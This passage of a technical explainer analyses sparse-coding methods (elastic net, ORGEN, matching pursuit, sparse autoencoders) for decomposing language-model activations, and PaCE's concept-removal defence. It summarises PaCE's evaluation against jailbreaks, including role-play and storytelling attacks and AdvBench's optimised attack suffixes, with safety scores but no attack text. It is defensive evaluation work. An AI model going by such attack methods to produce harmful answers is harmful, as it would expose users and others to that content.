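Raising the ridge weight would group synonyms more strongly, but it would also spread weight over atoms that overlap only slightly. Lorbert and colleagues object to using a single setting for all pairs and propose a penalty that depends on how similar each pair is. For two active atoms with similarity R, it equals R(w₁² + w₂²) + (1 − R)(|w₁| + |w₂|)², so similar atoms get a ridge penalty and dissimilar ones get a penalty equivalent to the lasso. This seems well suited to a concept dictionary, which has a few near-duplicates among thousands of unrelated atoms, but it requires a similarity matrix with 100 million entries for 10,000 atoms.

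Whether grouping is desirable depends on what the weights are for. In the simulation with 15 useful predictors, Zou and Hastie arranged them in three groups of five near-copies and gave them all the same true coefficient. The elastic net selected a median of 16 predictors, closer to the true 15 than the lasso's 11. With an activation, nobody knows whether "college" and "university" both contributed. The penalty alone could produce equal weights on two similar atoms, or a zero on one of them. If GPT-4 marks only one of two near-synonyms as undesirable, the amount PaCE removes depends on which one received the weight.

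### Searching a large dictionary

Coordinate descent over 10,000 atoms spends most of its time on atoms that end up with zero weight. PaCE instead uses ORGEN, a solver introduced in *Oracle Based Active Set Algorithm for Scalable Elastic Net Subspace Clustering* (You, Li and colleagues, 2016). ORGEN works on a small set of atoms and uses the residual to select them.

They write λ where PaCE writes τ, and multiply the squared error by γ/2 instead of multiplying the penalty by α. Dividing their whole sum by γ gives the form used here, with γ = 1/α, so PaCE's α of 0.05 corresponds to γ = 20.

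The oracle point, δ (delta), is the residual at the solution divided by α. Dividing the earlier conditions by α shows that an atom has a non-zero weight exactly when its absolute dot product with δ is greater than τ. The atoms are points on a sphere of radius 1, and those with non-zero weights lie in two opposite caps, centred on the directions of δ and −δ. You et al. call these caps the oracle region. An atom is in this region when the absolute cosine between it and δ is greater than τ divided by the length of δ.

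In the example with PaCE's settings, δ has a length of 8.8, so the cosine must exceed 0.108. "College" has a cosine of 0.113 with δ and is inside a cap, while "university" has 0.096 and is outside. Each cap extends almost 84 degrees from its centre, so in three dimensions the caps would together cover most of the sphere. In 5,120 dimensions they contain very few random directions, because a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.014 with δ.

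The name "oracle" refers to the fact that nobody can compute δ without already having the solution. ORGEN approaches it in rounds:

1. Choose a starting set of atoms. You and colleagues suggest solving the ridge problem, which has a direct formula, and taking the atoms with the largest weights.
2. Solve the elastic net using only the atoms in the set. Any solver will do.
3. Divide the resulting residual by α to get a provisional oracle point.
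4. Compare every atom in the dictionary with this point. The atoms inside the provisional oracle region form the new set.
5. Stop if the new set contains no atom that was missing from the old one. Otherwise, return to step 2.

Suppose we start with only "university" in the set. Its weight is (0.85 − 0.0475)/1.0025, or 0.80. The residual then has a dot product of 0.14 with "college", which is above the threshold of 0.0475, so ORGEN adds "college" to the set. It keeps "university", whose dot product with the residual is 0.0495, also above the threshold. Solving with both atoms gives a weight of 0.85 for "college" and 0 for "university". The new set contains only "college", which was already in the old set, so ORGEN stops.

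The final weights solve the problem for the full dictionary because every atom meets the conditions on r. Atoms in the final set meet them because step 2 solved the problem for that set, and the rest do because their dot products with the residual, checked in step 4, were too small to justify a non-zero weight.

ORGEN must also stop eventually. Dropping an atom outside the region doesn't change the minimum, because the atom's weight was already zero, and adding one inside the region lowers it. The minimum therefore falls in every round until the last, so no set of atoms can occur twice, and a finite dictionary has only finitely many sets. If a set grows too large to solve easily, one can add only the few atoms that best match the oracle point. The proof still holds as long as each round before the last adds at least one atom.

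We can also use the oracle region to predict whether adding atoms to a dictionary will change the weights. A new atom outside the region leaves the existing weights unchanged, but if a new atom is inside it, either that atom or another new one gets a non-zero weight. For example, if we add an atom for "insider trading" to PaCE, we can tell whether the code for a given activation will change by taking the new atom's dot product with the old oracle point.

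With the pure lasso, no atom lies strictly inside the region. The active atoms lie exactly on its edge, possibly alongside others with zero weight, so the oracle point no longer determines the weights. ORGEN then has to carry the current support over to the next round, and if several solutions exist, the one it reaches depends on where it started.

Chong You and colleagues tested ORGEN on random vectors in 100 dimensions, with dictionaries of 5,000 to 1 million atoms. It sped up all three standard solvers they tried, and the speedup grew with the dictionary. ORGEN slowed down as τ fell, since more atoms then have non-zero weights. Concept directions overlap more than random vectors do, so these timings may not carry over to PaCE. On real images, they stopped after at most two rounds because further rounds did not improve the clusters. The guarantee does not cover a run that stops early. Stopping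 early may be fine for clustering, but anyone who wants to read individual weights should let the algorithm finish.

### Why the length of the activation matters

You et al. assume that the data vector has length 1, as in the "college" example. A residual-stream activation can have any length, and changing the length without changing α changes the effect of the penalty.

If we multiply the activation and every weight by s, the squared error and the squared weights both grow by a factor of s², but the L1 term grows only by a factor of s. Making the activation s times longer is therefore equivalent to keeping its length and dividing the threshold by s, with the ridge weight unchanged. At a length of 20, PaCE's threshold of 0.0475 acts like a threshold of 0.0024 at length 1, which is slightly less than the ridge weight. The penalty then behaves as if α were about 0.005 and τ about 0.49.

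If the activation in the "college" example has a length of 100, its dot products with "college" and "university" are 90 and 85. PaCE's settings then give "college" a weight of 91.5 and "university" a weight of −1.9, close to the weights we get with no penalty. The negative weight only corrects a slight excess of "college". It doesn't mean that the activation represents the opposite of "university", since the activation and the "university" atom point in nearly the same direction.

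Luo and colleagues based their settings on the work of You and colleagues, but they list a single α for all their experiments and do not mention scaling the activation in their implementation details. You and colleagues set γ separately for each data point, as a multiple of the smallest γ that gives any non-zero weight, with multiples from 3 to 200 across their four datasets. In the "college" example, PaCE's γ of 20 is 19 times the smallest value when the activation has length 1, and about 1,900 times when it has length 100. The simplest safeguard is to divide each activation by its length, solve for the weights, and multiply them by the length afterwards, so that the same α and τ have the same effect at every layer.

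### Choosing atoms one at a time

Matching pursuit, which K-SVD uses to find its codes, needs no penalty. It picks one atom at a time and weights each atom by its dot product with the current residual.

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, show that the residual gets shorter with each step, eventually leaving only the part of the input that no combination of atoms can reach. After each step, the residual is at right angles to the atom just selected, but it may again overlap with atoms selected earlier.

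Orthogonal matching pursuit corrects for that overlap by recalculating the weights of all the selected atoms with least squares each time it adds one. This leaves the residual at right angles to all of them. The user sets k, the maximum number of atoms, whereas with the elastic net the user sets the penalty and the number of atoms varies from one activation to the next.

Neither version of matching pursuit has the grouping effect. In the "college" example, orthogonal matching pursuit first selects "college" with a weight of 0.90, compared with 0.85 for the lasso, because it has no penalty to shrink the weight. The dot product of the residual with "university" is then −0.005, so in a dictionary of 10,000 atoms the next one selected will almost certainly not be "university". If it were, the weights of "college" and "university" would become 0.95 and −0.05, the same as with no penalty.

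Its main weakness is that it never removes an atom it has selected. If the blended atom for "kill" matches an activation best at the start, it stays in the support even if later atoms explain the text better, although least squares can reduce its weight. ORGEN can drop any atom in any round, and if τ is below 1, its final answer does not depend on the order in which atoms were added. But ORGEN's guarantee concerns only the penalised sum, and neither method is sure to find the smallest set of atoms, let alone the concepts that the model used. Costa and colleagues cite a result that matching pursuit can recover the right atoms even from a highly coherent dictionary if the strong overlaps stay within small groups, as they roughly would for synonyms.

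### Computing the weights in one pass

An SAE computes the weights without a search, using one row of its encoder's matrix for each atom. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes this as amortised inference. Training the encoder takes a lot of compute but happens only once, and each new activation then takes very little.

However, the encoder calculates each weight without subtracting the other atoms' contributions. Suppose an encoder used the "college" and "university" atoms as its vectors and subtracted 0.05 from each dot product. The weights would be 0.85 and 0.80, and the rebuilt activation would have a length of 1.63 instead of 1. The sum that the lasso minimises would be 0.46, compared with 0.14 for the best weights and 0.50 with all weights at zero. The shortfall from the best code is called the amortisation gap. According to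 *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), it disappears only if the encoder is flexible enough and trained well enough to produce an optimal code for every activation.

Training helps because the encoder's vectors can differ from the atoms. With two atoms, the encoder can use vectors that cancel the overlap completely, but with 10,000 atoms in 5,120 dimensions it generally can't, because each vector would have to be at right angles to 9,999 atoms that together span the whole space. The encoder's constants then have to remove the overlaps, which works only if the overlaps are small enough. That is why, as Costa and colleagues point out, theory guarantees the right atoms after a single pass only for dictionaries with low coherence.

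They built an SAE whose encoder runs matching pursuit for a fixed number of steps and compared it with four one-pass SAEs on images of handwritten digits. With 10 atoms per image, the one-pass SAEs stopped improving as the dictionary grew, while the matching-pursuit SAE kept improving. Its dictionary was more coherent than those of the one-pass SAEs, but the atoms it selected for any one image overlapped less. This supports the explanation about coherence, though handwritten digits are much simpler than language-model activations.

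The usual argument for a single pass is speed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, states that solving for each activation separately does not scale to modern language models. PaCE's elastic net takes about 0.4 seconds per activation, so coding the 8 billion activations that Bricken and colleagues used to train their SAE would take about a century if done one at a time. PaCE avoids most of this computation by solving once per layer for the first token of a response and reusing the weights for the rest.

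However, the review's statement is too sweeping for matching pursuit. DB-KSVD applies matching pursuit to millions of activations within minutes, and *Beyond SAEs* (2026), which proposes a return to sparse coding, evaluates language-model dictionaries with up to 16 atoms per dimension. The number of activations is the practical limit for the elastic net. Decomposing a few dozen per prompt is manageable, but labelling every token in a large collection of text is not, at least at PaCE's speed.

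## Choosing the penalties and testing the weights

Someone has to choose α and τ before a solver can find the best weights for them. Luo and colleagues compared five values of τ by how safely the model answered jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers, after PaCE had edited its activations. An automatic scorer rated the answers.

| τ | Safety score (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 (ridge) | 68.9 |
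| 0.35 | 65.4 |
| 0.65 | 71.6 |
| 0.95 | 72.0 |
| 1 (lasso) | 66.5 |

PaCE uses τ = 0.95, which scored best of the five values tested. But the scores fall, rise and fall again as τ increases, and each is a single number without an error bar, so it is hard to tell whether 0.95 is really better than 0.65, or even than ridge regression. The best and worst values of τ differ by only 6.6 points, while removing 50 undesirable concepts instead of 10 raised the score by 11.4 points in another of the paper's tests.

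The drop at the end is the most puzzling. If α stayed the same, going from τ = 0.95 to the lasso barely changes the threshold and removes only a small ridge weight. That ridge weight could matter if the supports are large, as the previous section explained. The drop could also be mostly chance, and repeating the test on several sets of prompts would help show whether it is.

Even a reliable safety score would not show that the weights are correct. Ridge regression gives some weight to almost all of the 10,000 atoms, so its code is useless as a list of the concepts in a text, yet ridge scored higher than the lasso. Removing the wrong concepts can also make an answer safer, for instance by making the model more likely to refuse.

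Luo and colleagues also compared the elastic net with orthogonal matching pursuit limited to k atoms:

| Method | Seconds per activation | Safety score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching pursuit, k = 50 | 0.045 | 63.1 |
| Matching pursuit, k = 100 | 0.182 | 64.4 |
| Matching pursuit, k = 150 | 0.381 | 66.9 |
| Matching pursuit, k = 200 | 0.749 | 70.8 |
| Elastic net | 0.411 | 72.0 |

With 150 atoms, matching pursuit takes about as long as the elastic net and scores 5.1 points lower. But matching pursuit's score was still rising at 200 atoms, the highest limit tested, and the comparison does not include the number of atoms in the elastic net's codes. If those codes contained several hundred atoms, the elastic net may have scored higher only because it used more of them.

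### When the correct weights are recoverable

Suppose that an activation really is a weighted sum of a few atoms, with nothing left over. Whether we can find those atoms depends on how much the atoms in the dictionary overlap. The simplest measure of overlap is the coherence, μ (mu), which is the largest absolute cosine between two different atoms. If the activation's code has fewer than

(1 + 1/μ) / 2

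atoms, no other code that short gives the same activation.

To see why, suppose that two different codes gave the same activation. Subtracting one from the other leaves m atoms whose weighted sum is zero. Let w be the largest of these weights in absolute value. The dot product of the sum with that weight's atom is w plus m − 1 other terms, each at most μ|w| in size. These terms can cancel w only if (m − 1)μ is at least 1, so m must be at least 1 + 1/μ. Two codes that each have fewer than half that many atoms have too few in total.

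This is the uniqueness theorem of Donoho and Elad (2003). Below the same limit, L1 minimisation and orthogonal matching pursuit both find the correct code. With a coherence of 0.06, the limit is 8.8, so the guarantee covers codes of up to 8 atoms. With a coherence of 0.9, the limit is 1.06, so it covers only codes of one atom.

A dictionary of PaCE's size, with 10,000 atoms in 5,120 dimensions, has a coherence of at least about 0.0098, so the guarantee covers at most 51 atoms. Random directions would have a coherence of about 0.08, which would lower the limit to 6. A single pair of near-duplicates, such as "supper" and "Supper", lowers it to one atom for the whole dictionary.

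But the guarantee is a sufficient condition, so L1 minimisation may still recover a code that fails it. The atoms a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (0.6, 0.8) from the first section have a coherence of 0.8, so the guarantee covers only codes that use one atom. L1 minimisation still finds the correct weights for 3a − 4b, which uses two atoms, although for 3a + 4b it returns 5c instead.

The lasso's irrepresentability condition explains the difference. It requires that no atom outside the correct support be too good a substitute for the atoms inside it. To check this, we fit the outside atom with the inside ones by least squares, reverse the sign of any coefficient whose atom has a negative weight in the code, and add up the coefficients. The total must lie between −1 and 1. Since c is 0.6a + 0.8b, the total is 1.4 for 3a + 4b, which fails the condition, and −0.2 for 3a − 4b, which meets it.

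Near-synonyms can pass this test, but only narrowly. If "college" is active and "university" is not, the total is their cosine, 0.95, which leaves a margin of 0.05. With the previous section's lasso threshold of 0.05, "university" enters the support if something else in the activation raises its dot product by more than 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025.

The irrepresentability condition depends on the support and on the signs of the weights, so a dictionary can satisfy it for one activation and violate it for another. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) states that the overcomplete dictionaries of language models necessarily violate the condition. Every overcomplete dictionary does violate it for some supports, but not necessarily for the support of a given activation.

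### An elastic net with a separate penalty for each atom

Chaudhry and colleagues propose training an SAE with an adaptive elastic net, which they hope will solve two problems: dead atoms and the shrinkage of active weights. An atom is dead when the encoder computes a negative value for it on every activation. It then receives no training signal and stays at zero permanently.

In the notation of the previous section, training minimises the average of

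½ × (length of r)² + λ₁ × (v₁|w₁| + v₂|w₂| + …) + λ₂ × L2²

where each atom has its own multiplier, v. An atom's threshold is therefore λ₁v, and the ridge weight is 2λ₂. For Llama 3.1 8B they set λ₂ to 0.0001, which makes the ridge weight 0.0002, less than a tenth of PaCE's.

The multipliers come from a running average of each atom's weight during training. The mean of these averages over the most active 5% of atoms is the reference level. An atom's multiplier is the ratio of the reference level to the atom's own average, raised to a power and limited to between 0.01 and 10. With a power of 0.5, an atom at a hundredth of the reference level gets a multiplier of 10, and an atom at four times the reference level gets 0.5. The penalty therefore shrinks the weights of rarely used atoms more than those of busy atoms. All multipliers stay at 1 for the first 4,000 training steps, so that new atoms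 have time to come into use.

They prove that when an activation moves by some distance, the best weights move by at most 1/(2√(2λ₂)) times that distance. The proof also works for PaCE's penalty, where the factor is 10. In the "college" example, swapping the dot products of 0.90 and 0.85 requires moving the activation by 0.32, and the weights then move by 1.2, well within the limit of 3.2. The code then lists "university" instead of "college", so limiting how far the weights move does not keep the support the same.

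A second theorem concerns whether the method finds the correct atoms. It assumes that each atom's running average approaches its average in the correct code, which is zero for an atom that doesn't belong there. This nearly assumes the conclusion. The theorem also covers only which atoms the data ever use, whereas a reader of a code wants to know which atoms one activation uses.

Chaudhry and colleagues compared their method with a TopK SAE, which keeps the k largest encoder results for each activation and sets the rest to zero. For the first test, they built a dictionary of 1,024 atoms in 256 dimensions. Each atom was a mix of its own random direction and one shared by all atoms, so a typical pair had a cosine of about 0.9. They made artificial activations from 16 atoms each. The other tests used activations from Pythia-70M and Llama 3.1 8B, with dictionaries of 4,096 and 131,072 atoms respectively.

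| Data | Active atoms (approx.) | Dead atoms: TopK | Dead atoms: adaptive | Variance explained: TopK | Variance explained: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 16 | 97.7% | 40.9% | 47.0% | 50.7% |
| Artificial | 32 | 96.5% | 41.0% | 54.7% | 66.5% |
| Pythia-70M | 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 68.0% | 63.2% |
| Pythia-70M | 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 76.0% | 71.9% |
| Pythia-70M | 128 | 12.0% | 3.1% | 90.4% | 85.4% |
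| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 50.5% | 19.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64 | 80.2% | 45.0% | 58.0% | 40.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 65.6% | 46.9% |

The adaptive SAE clearly does better on the artificial data, the only test in which the correct atoms are known. However, the evaluation covers only reconstruction, sparsity and how much of the dictionary the SAE uses. It does not check whether the SAE's atoms match the ones that generated the data.

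On the language models, the adaptive SAE usually has fewer dead atoms than TopK but always reconstructs the activations less accurately. On Llama, it explains less of the variance with 128 active atoms than TopK does with 32. The difference in dead atoms is partly due to the baseline, which lacks the extra training term that TopK SAEs normally use to revive dead atoms. The term was left out to compare the methods without such aids, so the TopK figures are probably worse than a practitioner would get.

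Shrinkage also remained. With 128 active atoms on Pythia, the rebuilt activations had 87.6% of the original L1 size, compared with 95.4% for TopK. It is also unclear why there were fewer dead atoms. An appendix attributes this to heavier penalties on busy atoms, but the formula gives those atoms lighter penalties.

Their result for the plain elastic net is the most relevant to PaCE. On Pythia, the elastic net left more than 200 atoms active, with a median condition number above 10¹³. The condition number is the largest squared length divided by the smallest, among all combinations of the active atoms whose weights have an L2 norm of 1. A huge value means that the atoms in some combination cancel almost completely, so the data barely constrain that combination's weights.

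This suggests that PaCE could have the same problem, but the figures may overstate it. Chaudhry and colleagues compute the condition number for all atoms active anywhere in a batch of activations. If there are more than 512 of them, they must be linearly dependent, because Pythia's activations have only 512 dimensions. They also tried λ₁ only up to 0.01 with the plain elastic net, compared with 0.05 for the pure L1 penalty, so a stronger penalty might have given smaller supports. Their SAE computes the weights in one pass using learned atoms, while PaCE solves for them exactly using fixed atoms. Measuring the support size and condition number of PaCE's own codes would show whether it has the problem, and would take very little work.

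### Too few active atoms

Researchers usually compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against the number of active atoms. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, show that the wrong dictionary can look better on such a plot.

The first experiment used artificial activations made from five orthogonal features, of which two were active on average. The first feature tended to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an average of two active atoms learned all five features correctly. Another SAE started at the correct solution but could use only 1.8 active atoms on average. Training moved it away from that solution, and the atoms for the other four features each gained a positive component of the first feature. When the first feature instead tended not to occur with the others, those four atoms gained a negative component of it. Similarly, if French poetry and Harry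 Potter rarely occur together, an atom for French poetry could contain a negative component of the Harry Potter direction.

A larger test had 50 features, with 11 active on average. When limited to five active atoms, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with exactly the right atoms. The trained SAE's wrong atoms do better because five atoms have to cover about 11 features, and an atom that includes a little of the features that often accompany its own makes up for some of those left out.

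Allowing 18 active atoms also led to some mixing, but many atoms were still correct. An SAE that started with too many active atoms recovered when the number was reduced to 11 during training, but one that started with too few did not fully recover.

To find the right number of active atoms without knowing the true features, they compute the average absolute cosine over all pairs of atoms, because they expect atoms to overlap more when they mix the same features. In the artificial data, this average was lowest at 11 active atoms. For SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the average rose sharply once the number of active atoms fell below about 200. Classifiers using a few SAE atoms also worked best at roughly that number. Many published SAEs have fewer than 100 active atoms.

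For one Gemma layer, though, the curve was nearly flat over a wide range. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure mainly for ruling out numbers that are clearly too low. The measure also can't distinguish mixing from genuine overlap. If a model places "cat" and "dog" close together, even a perfect dictionary would have overlapping atoms.

PaCE's atoms are fixed, so a badly chosen penalty can't distort them, and their average cosine doesn't help in choosing α. But too strong a penalty can still distort the weights in a similar way, by favouring blended atoms such as the one for "kill".

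### Dictionaries that change from run to run

Training starts from random numbers, so different runs can learn different atoms. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) cite an experiment by Paulo and Belrose (2025) in which SAEs trained on the same Llama-3-8B data shared only about 30% of their atoms. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs of similar sparsity. Delisle and Tan also cite Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), who found that the subspaces the atoms span mostly recur even when the individual atoms do not. Two runs may therefore find the same region of activation space but divide it into different atoms.

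The atoms that matter most to a model can be less consistent across runs than the dictionary as a whole. Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs on ten models and ranked the atoms by how much the model's predictions worsened when they set an atom's weight to zero. They counted an atom as shared if another run had an atom with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. In five of the models, only 5–11% of the top 50 atoms were shared, compared with 47–63% of the whole dictionary.

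The cause is massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few entries of the activation at a few tokens. They make the first principal component account for 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of these models. An SAE can rebuild this component with one atom that points along it, or with several atoms that point partly along it and cancel in other directions. TopK limits only the number of atoms, so it allows either solution, and each run finds a different set. Setting one atom in a cancelling set to zero breaks the cancellation and worsens the model's predictions, which is why these atoms rank so high.

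An L1 penalty favors atoms that point fully along the component, because atoms that point only partly along it need larger weights in total. When Delisle and Tan added an L1 penalty to a TopK SAE for GPT-2, the share of top-50 atoms that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%. Yet the number of partly aligned atoms grew from 65 to 1,307 per run, although 72% of them now recurred. An L1 penalty can therefore make the choice of atoms repeatable, but the chosen atoms are not necessarily the ones the model uses.

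Massive activations also make reconstruction look better than it is. If one component holds a fraction s of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, the unexplained fraction of the remaining variance is about the total unexplained fraction divided by 1 − s. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained.

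The simplest remedy is to remove the first component before training and add it back to the rebuilt activation. In the affected models, this raised agreement among the top 50 atoms to between 73% and 99.5%. Agreement across the whole dictionary stayed between 44% and 68%, so massive activations explain only part of the disagreement between runs.

PaCE may avoid the problem because it decomposes an activation from the end of the prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first component's share falls from 97% to 3% when the first token of each text is left out, though Llama 2 was not among the ten models. If a large component were present at the end of the prompt, PaCE's atoms would be poorly suited to rebuilding it, because they come from differences between activations, which cancel whatever the activations have in common.

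Atoms also depend on the size of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found that a single atom for base64 text (a way of writing data as letters and digits) in a small SAE became several atoms in a larger one, including one for digits in base64 and one for letters. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that L1 dictionary learning causes such splits even if the model has a general concept of base64, because in an optimal dictionary no atom is active only when another atom is.

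Suppose the model represents base64 as (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) when the text is a digit. Coding a base64 digit with both atoms gives an L1 penalty of 2. A single atom for "digit in base64", pointing along (1, 1), needs a weight of only 1.41, so training will learn the single atom if the dictionary has enough room. Dorrell shows that, in the limit of a very wide dictionary, every direction that occurs in the data gets its own atom. The number of atoms is therefore partly a choice about how finely to divide the concepts, and two dictionaries of different sizes can both be optimal but divide them differently.

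Even an atom that recurs in every run may have nothing to do with the concept being studied. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) tests for this with knockoffs, which are artificial weights with the same correlations as the real ones but no link to the labels. An atom passes if it predicts the labels clearly better than its knockoff does. Of 512 very active atoms in a Pythia-70M SAE, 129 passed for the sentiment of film reviews, with a target of at most 10% false discoveries. Enkhbayar treats the rest as noise or spurious correlations, but the method does not count the relevant atoms it misses. It also models the weights as Gaussian, which fits poorly because most are zero.

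### A procedure for testing a code

The following steps suit a fixed dictionary like PaCE's. They test whether a code is stable and whether the solver can find atoms known to be present, but they cannot show that the model uses those atoms.

1. Subtract the average activation. If the first principal component holds most of the remaining variance, remove it as well. Then scale each activation to length 1.
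2. Merge near-duplicate atoms and record which words each merged atom covers.
3. Sweep the threshold and the ridge weight separately. Changing τ while α stays the same changes both at once, so it is unclear which of them caused any difference.
4. For each pair of settings, plot the error against the average support size, and do the same for a random dictionary of equal size. The plot shows where extra atoms stop helping much, but the lowest error at a given size is not proof of the best code.
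5. Make test activations with known codes. Pick a few atoms, including some that overlap, add them together with realistic weights, and add the residual from a real activation. Then solve for the weights and count how many of the chosen atoms come back. Repeating this with more and more atoms gives a practical limit on support size, which is more informative than the coherence bound.
6. Perturb real activations and solve again. One can add a little random noise, paraphrase the text, or use atoms extracted from a different half of the scenarios. Compare the two supports by dividing the number of atoms in both by the number in either. When the dot products for "college" and "university" swap, this overlap is 0 with PaCE's settings and 1 with τ = 0.5.
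7. Keep the support fixed and refit the weights by least squares, which removes the shrinkage. Any near-synonyms that remain in the support need a small ridge weight here too, because least squares alone can exaggerate the difference between their weights.
8. Report the support size, the error, and how often each atom appeared across the perturbed runs. If "college" appears in 60 runs out of 100 and "university" in the other 40, the result to report is "college or university", with a combined weight.

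## Removing concepts from an activation

PaCE uses its sparse codes to change what the model writes. For each task, GPT-4 scores the concepts in the dictionary by how closely they relate to the unwanted behaviour, and PaCE treats the 50 highest-scoring ones as undesirable. When a prompt arrives, PaCE carries out four steps at each of 19 consecutive layers:

1. Decompose the activation into weighted atoms plus a residual.
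2. Set the weights of the undesirable concepts to zero.
3. Add up the weighted atoms that remain.
4. Add the residual back and pass the result to the next layer.

The result is the original activation minus each undesirable atom times its weight. If all 50 weights are already zero, the activation doesn't change.

PaCE edits the layers in order, so each layer receives an activation that already reflects the earlier edits. Editing a single layer might not be enough, because later layers add to the running sum and could reintroduce the concept.

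Luo and colleagues reuse the first token's weights for the rest of the answer, which can run to 512 tokens. PaCE therefore subtracts the same vector from a given layer's activation at every token, even if the answer changes subject.

Negative weights are a problem for this procedure. If the weight on "harmful" is −0.5, setting it to zero adds half of the atom to the activation. If the atom points towards harmful texts, this makes the activation more harmful. Luo and colleagues read a negative weight as pointing away from a concept. In one of their examples, the code for a prompt points towards "irrational" and against "conclusive". PaCE could zero only the weights whose sign indicates that the concept is present, but the atoms' signs are arbitrary, so someone would first have to make them consistent.

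### The red apple

Luo and colleagues explain their method with an activation for "red apple", from which we want to remove "red". Let red = (1, 0) and apple = (0.6, 0.8). Both atoms have length 1, and their cosine is 0.6. The activation is their sum, (1.6, 0.8).

Orthogonal projection, one of the two simpler methods, removes everything along the red direction. The dot product of the activation with red is 1.6, and subtracting 1.6 × red leaves (0, 0.8). This also removes apple's component of 0.6 along red, so the result is shorter than apple and points in a different direction.

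Oblique projection writes the activation as 1 × red + 1 × apple, then drops the red term. This leaves the apple atom, (0.6, 0.8), intact. Orthogonal projection subtracts more of red, until the result is at right angles to red.

The other simple method, vector addition, subtracts a fixed multiple of red. With a strength of 1 it happens to give the right answer here, but it fails on an activation that contains no red:

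| Method | Result for "red apple" | Result for "apple" |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal projection | (0, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) |
| Vector addition, strength 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.4, 0.8) |
| Oblique projection | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) |

These figures for oblique projection assume exact weights. PaCE's penalty shrinks both weights for "red apple" from 1 to 0.97. The other 3% of red stays in the residual, which PaCE adds back, so the result is (0.63, 0.8).

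The advantage depends on having "apple" in the dictionary. If "red" is the only atom, the best weight without a penalty is 1.6, and removing that much "red" leaves (0, 0.8), as orthogonal projection does. Luo and colleagues prove that the two methods are always the same when there is no penalty and the dictionary contains only undesirable atoms.

They also present vector addition as a special case, with one atom and a ridge penalty, but this works for only one activation at a time. The ridge weight scales the dot product, so the amount removed still varies with the activation. Matching a fixed strength would take a different ridge weight for each activation.

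A poor substitute for "apple" causes a different error. If the dictionary has "fruit" = (0.8, 0.6) instead, the exact code is 0.53 × red + 1.33 × fruit, and removing red leaves (1.07, 0.8), which still contains almost half of the original red. The amount of a concept that PaCE removes therefore depends on the benign atoms as well as the concept's own atom.

### Results on Llama 2

Luo and colleagues presented PaCE at NeurIPS 2024. They tested it on Llama 2 7B and 13B with three tasks: resisting jailbreaks, writing accurate biographies and avoiding negative language about social groups.

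The jailbreaks come from SafeEdit, a benchmark with its own safety scorer and nine categories, such as illegal activities, privacy and bias. The first baseline, prompting, gives the model the list of undesirable concepts with an instruction to avoid them. Vector addition and orthogonal projection remove only the concept "harmful". The safety scores below are unweighted averages over the nine categories. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

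| Method | Safety (%), 7B | Safety (%), 13B | MMLU (%), 7B | MMLU (%), 13B | Seconds per token, 7B | Seconds per token, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 15.0 | 16.6 | 43.4 | 54.9 | 0.041 | 0.076 |
| Prompting | 64.8 | 58.7 | 15.4 | 52.1 | – | – |
| Vector addition | 59.2 | 69.9 | 29.0 | 51.6 | 0.062 | 0.109 |
| Orthogonal projection | 58.9 | 62.1 | 34.1 | 52.9 | 0.514 | 0.780 |
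| PaCE | 72.0 | 96.5 | 37.1 | 54.1 | 0.119 | 0.149 |

PaCE has the highest average safety score on both models. It leads in all nine categories on the larger model and in six on the smaller one, where its score for pornography, 46.2%, is the lowest of the four methods.

The loss of general knowledge also differs between the models. MMLU scores fall by 6.3 points for the 7B model but only 0.8 for the 13B model. Random guessing scores about 25%, so the 7B model loses roughly a third of its margin over guessing. Prompting lowers the 7B model's score to 15.4%, well below guessing, probably because the list of forbidden concepts kept it from answering in the expected form.

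PaCE takes about three times as long per token as the unedited 7B model and twice as long as the 13B model. It was faster than orthogonal projection in Luo and colleagues' test, but projecting out one direction requires only a dot product and a subtraction at each layer, so the half-second per token they measured for projection probably comes from the implementation.

Luo and colleagues kept only prompts on which the unedited model had scored below 50%, which makes the gains over that model look larger. That is reasonable for testing a defence, but if the model's answers vary from run to run, asking it the same prompts again would raise its average score. The selection doesn't explain why PaCE beats the other methods, which were tested on the same prompts.

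The methods' scores are much closer on a second set of attacks, AdvBench, which appends an automatically optimised string to a harmful request. On the 7B model, PaCE scores 96.7%, vector addition 94.5% and prompting 91.9%. Luo and colleagues suggest that role-play and storytelling jailbreaks mix more concepts together, so careful decomposition matters more for them.

Biographies were scored with FactScore, which breaks a text into single claims and checks each one. PaCE removed 50 concepts that GPT-4 had linked to hallucination, while the vector methods removed "fabrication". On one of the benchmark's two subsets, PaCE raised the score from 18.4% to 27.7% for the 7B model and from 44.1% to 64.8% for the 13B model. On the other, it raised the score from 15.4% to 30.8% and from 41.8% to 76.4%. Prompting did slightly better than PaCE in one of these four comparisons, scoring 28.6% on the first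 subset with the 7B model.

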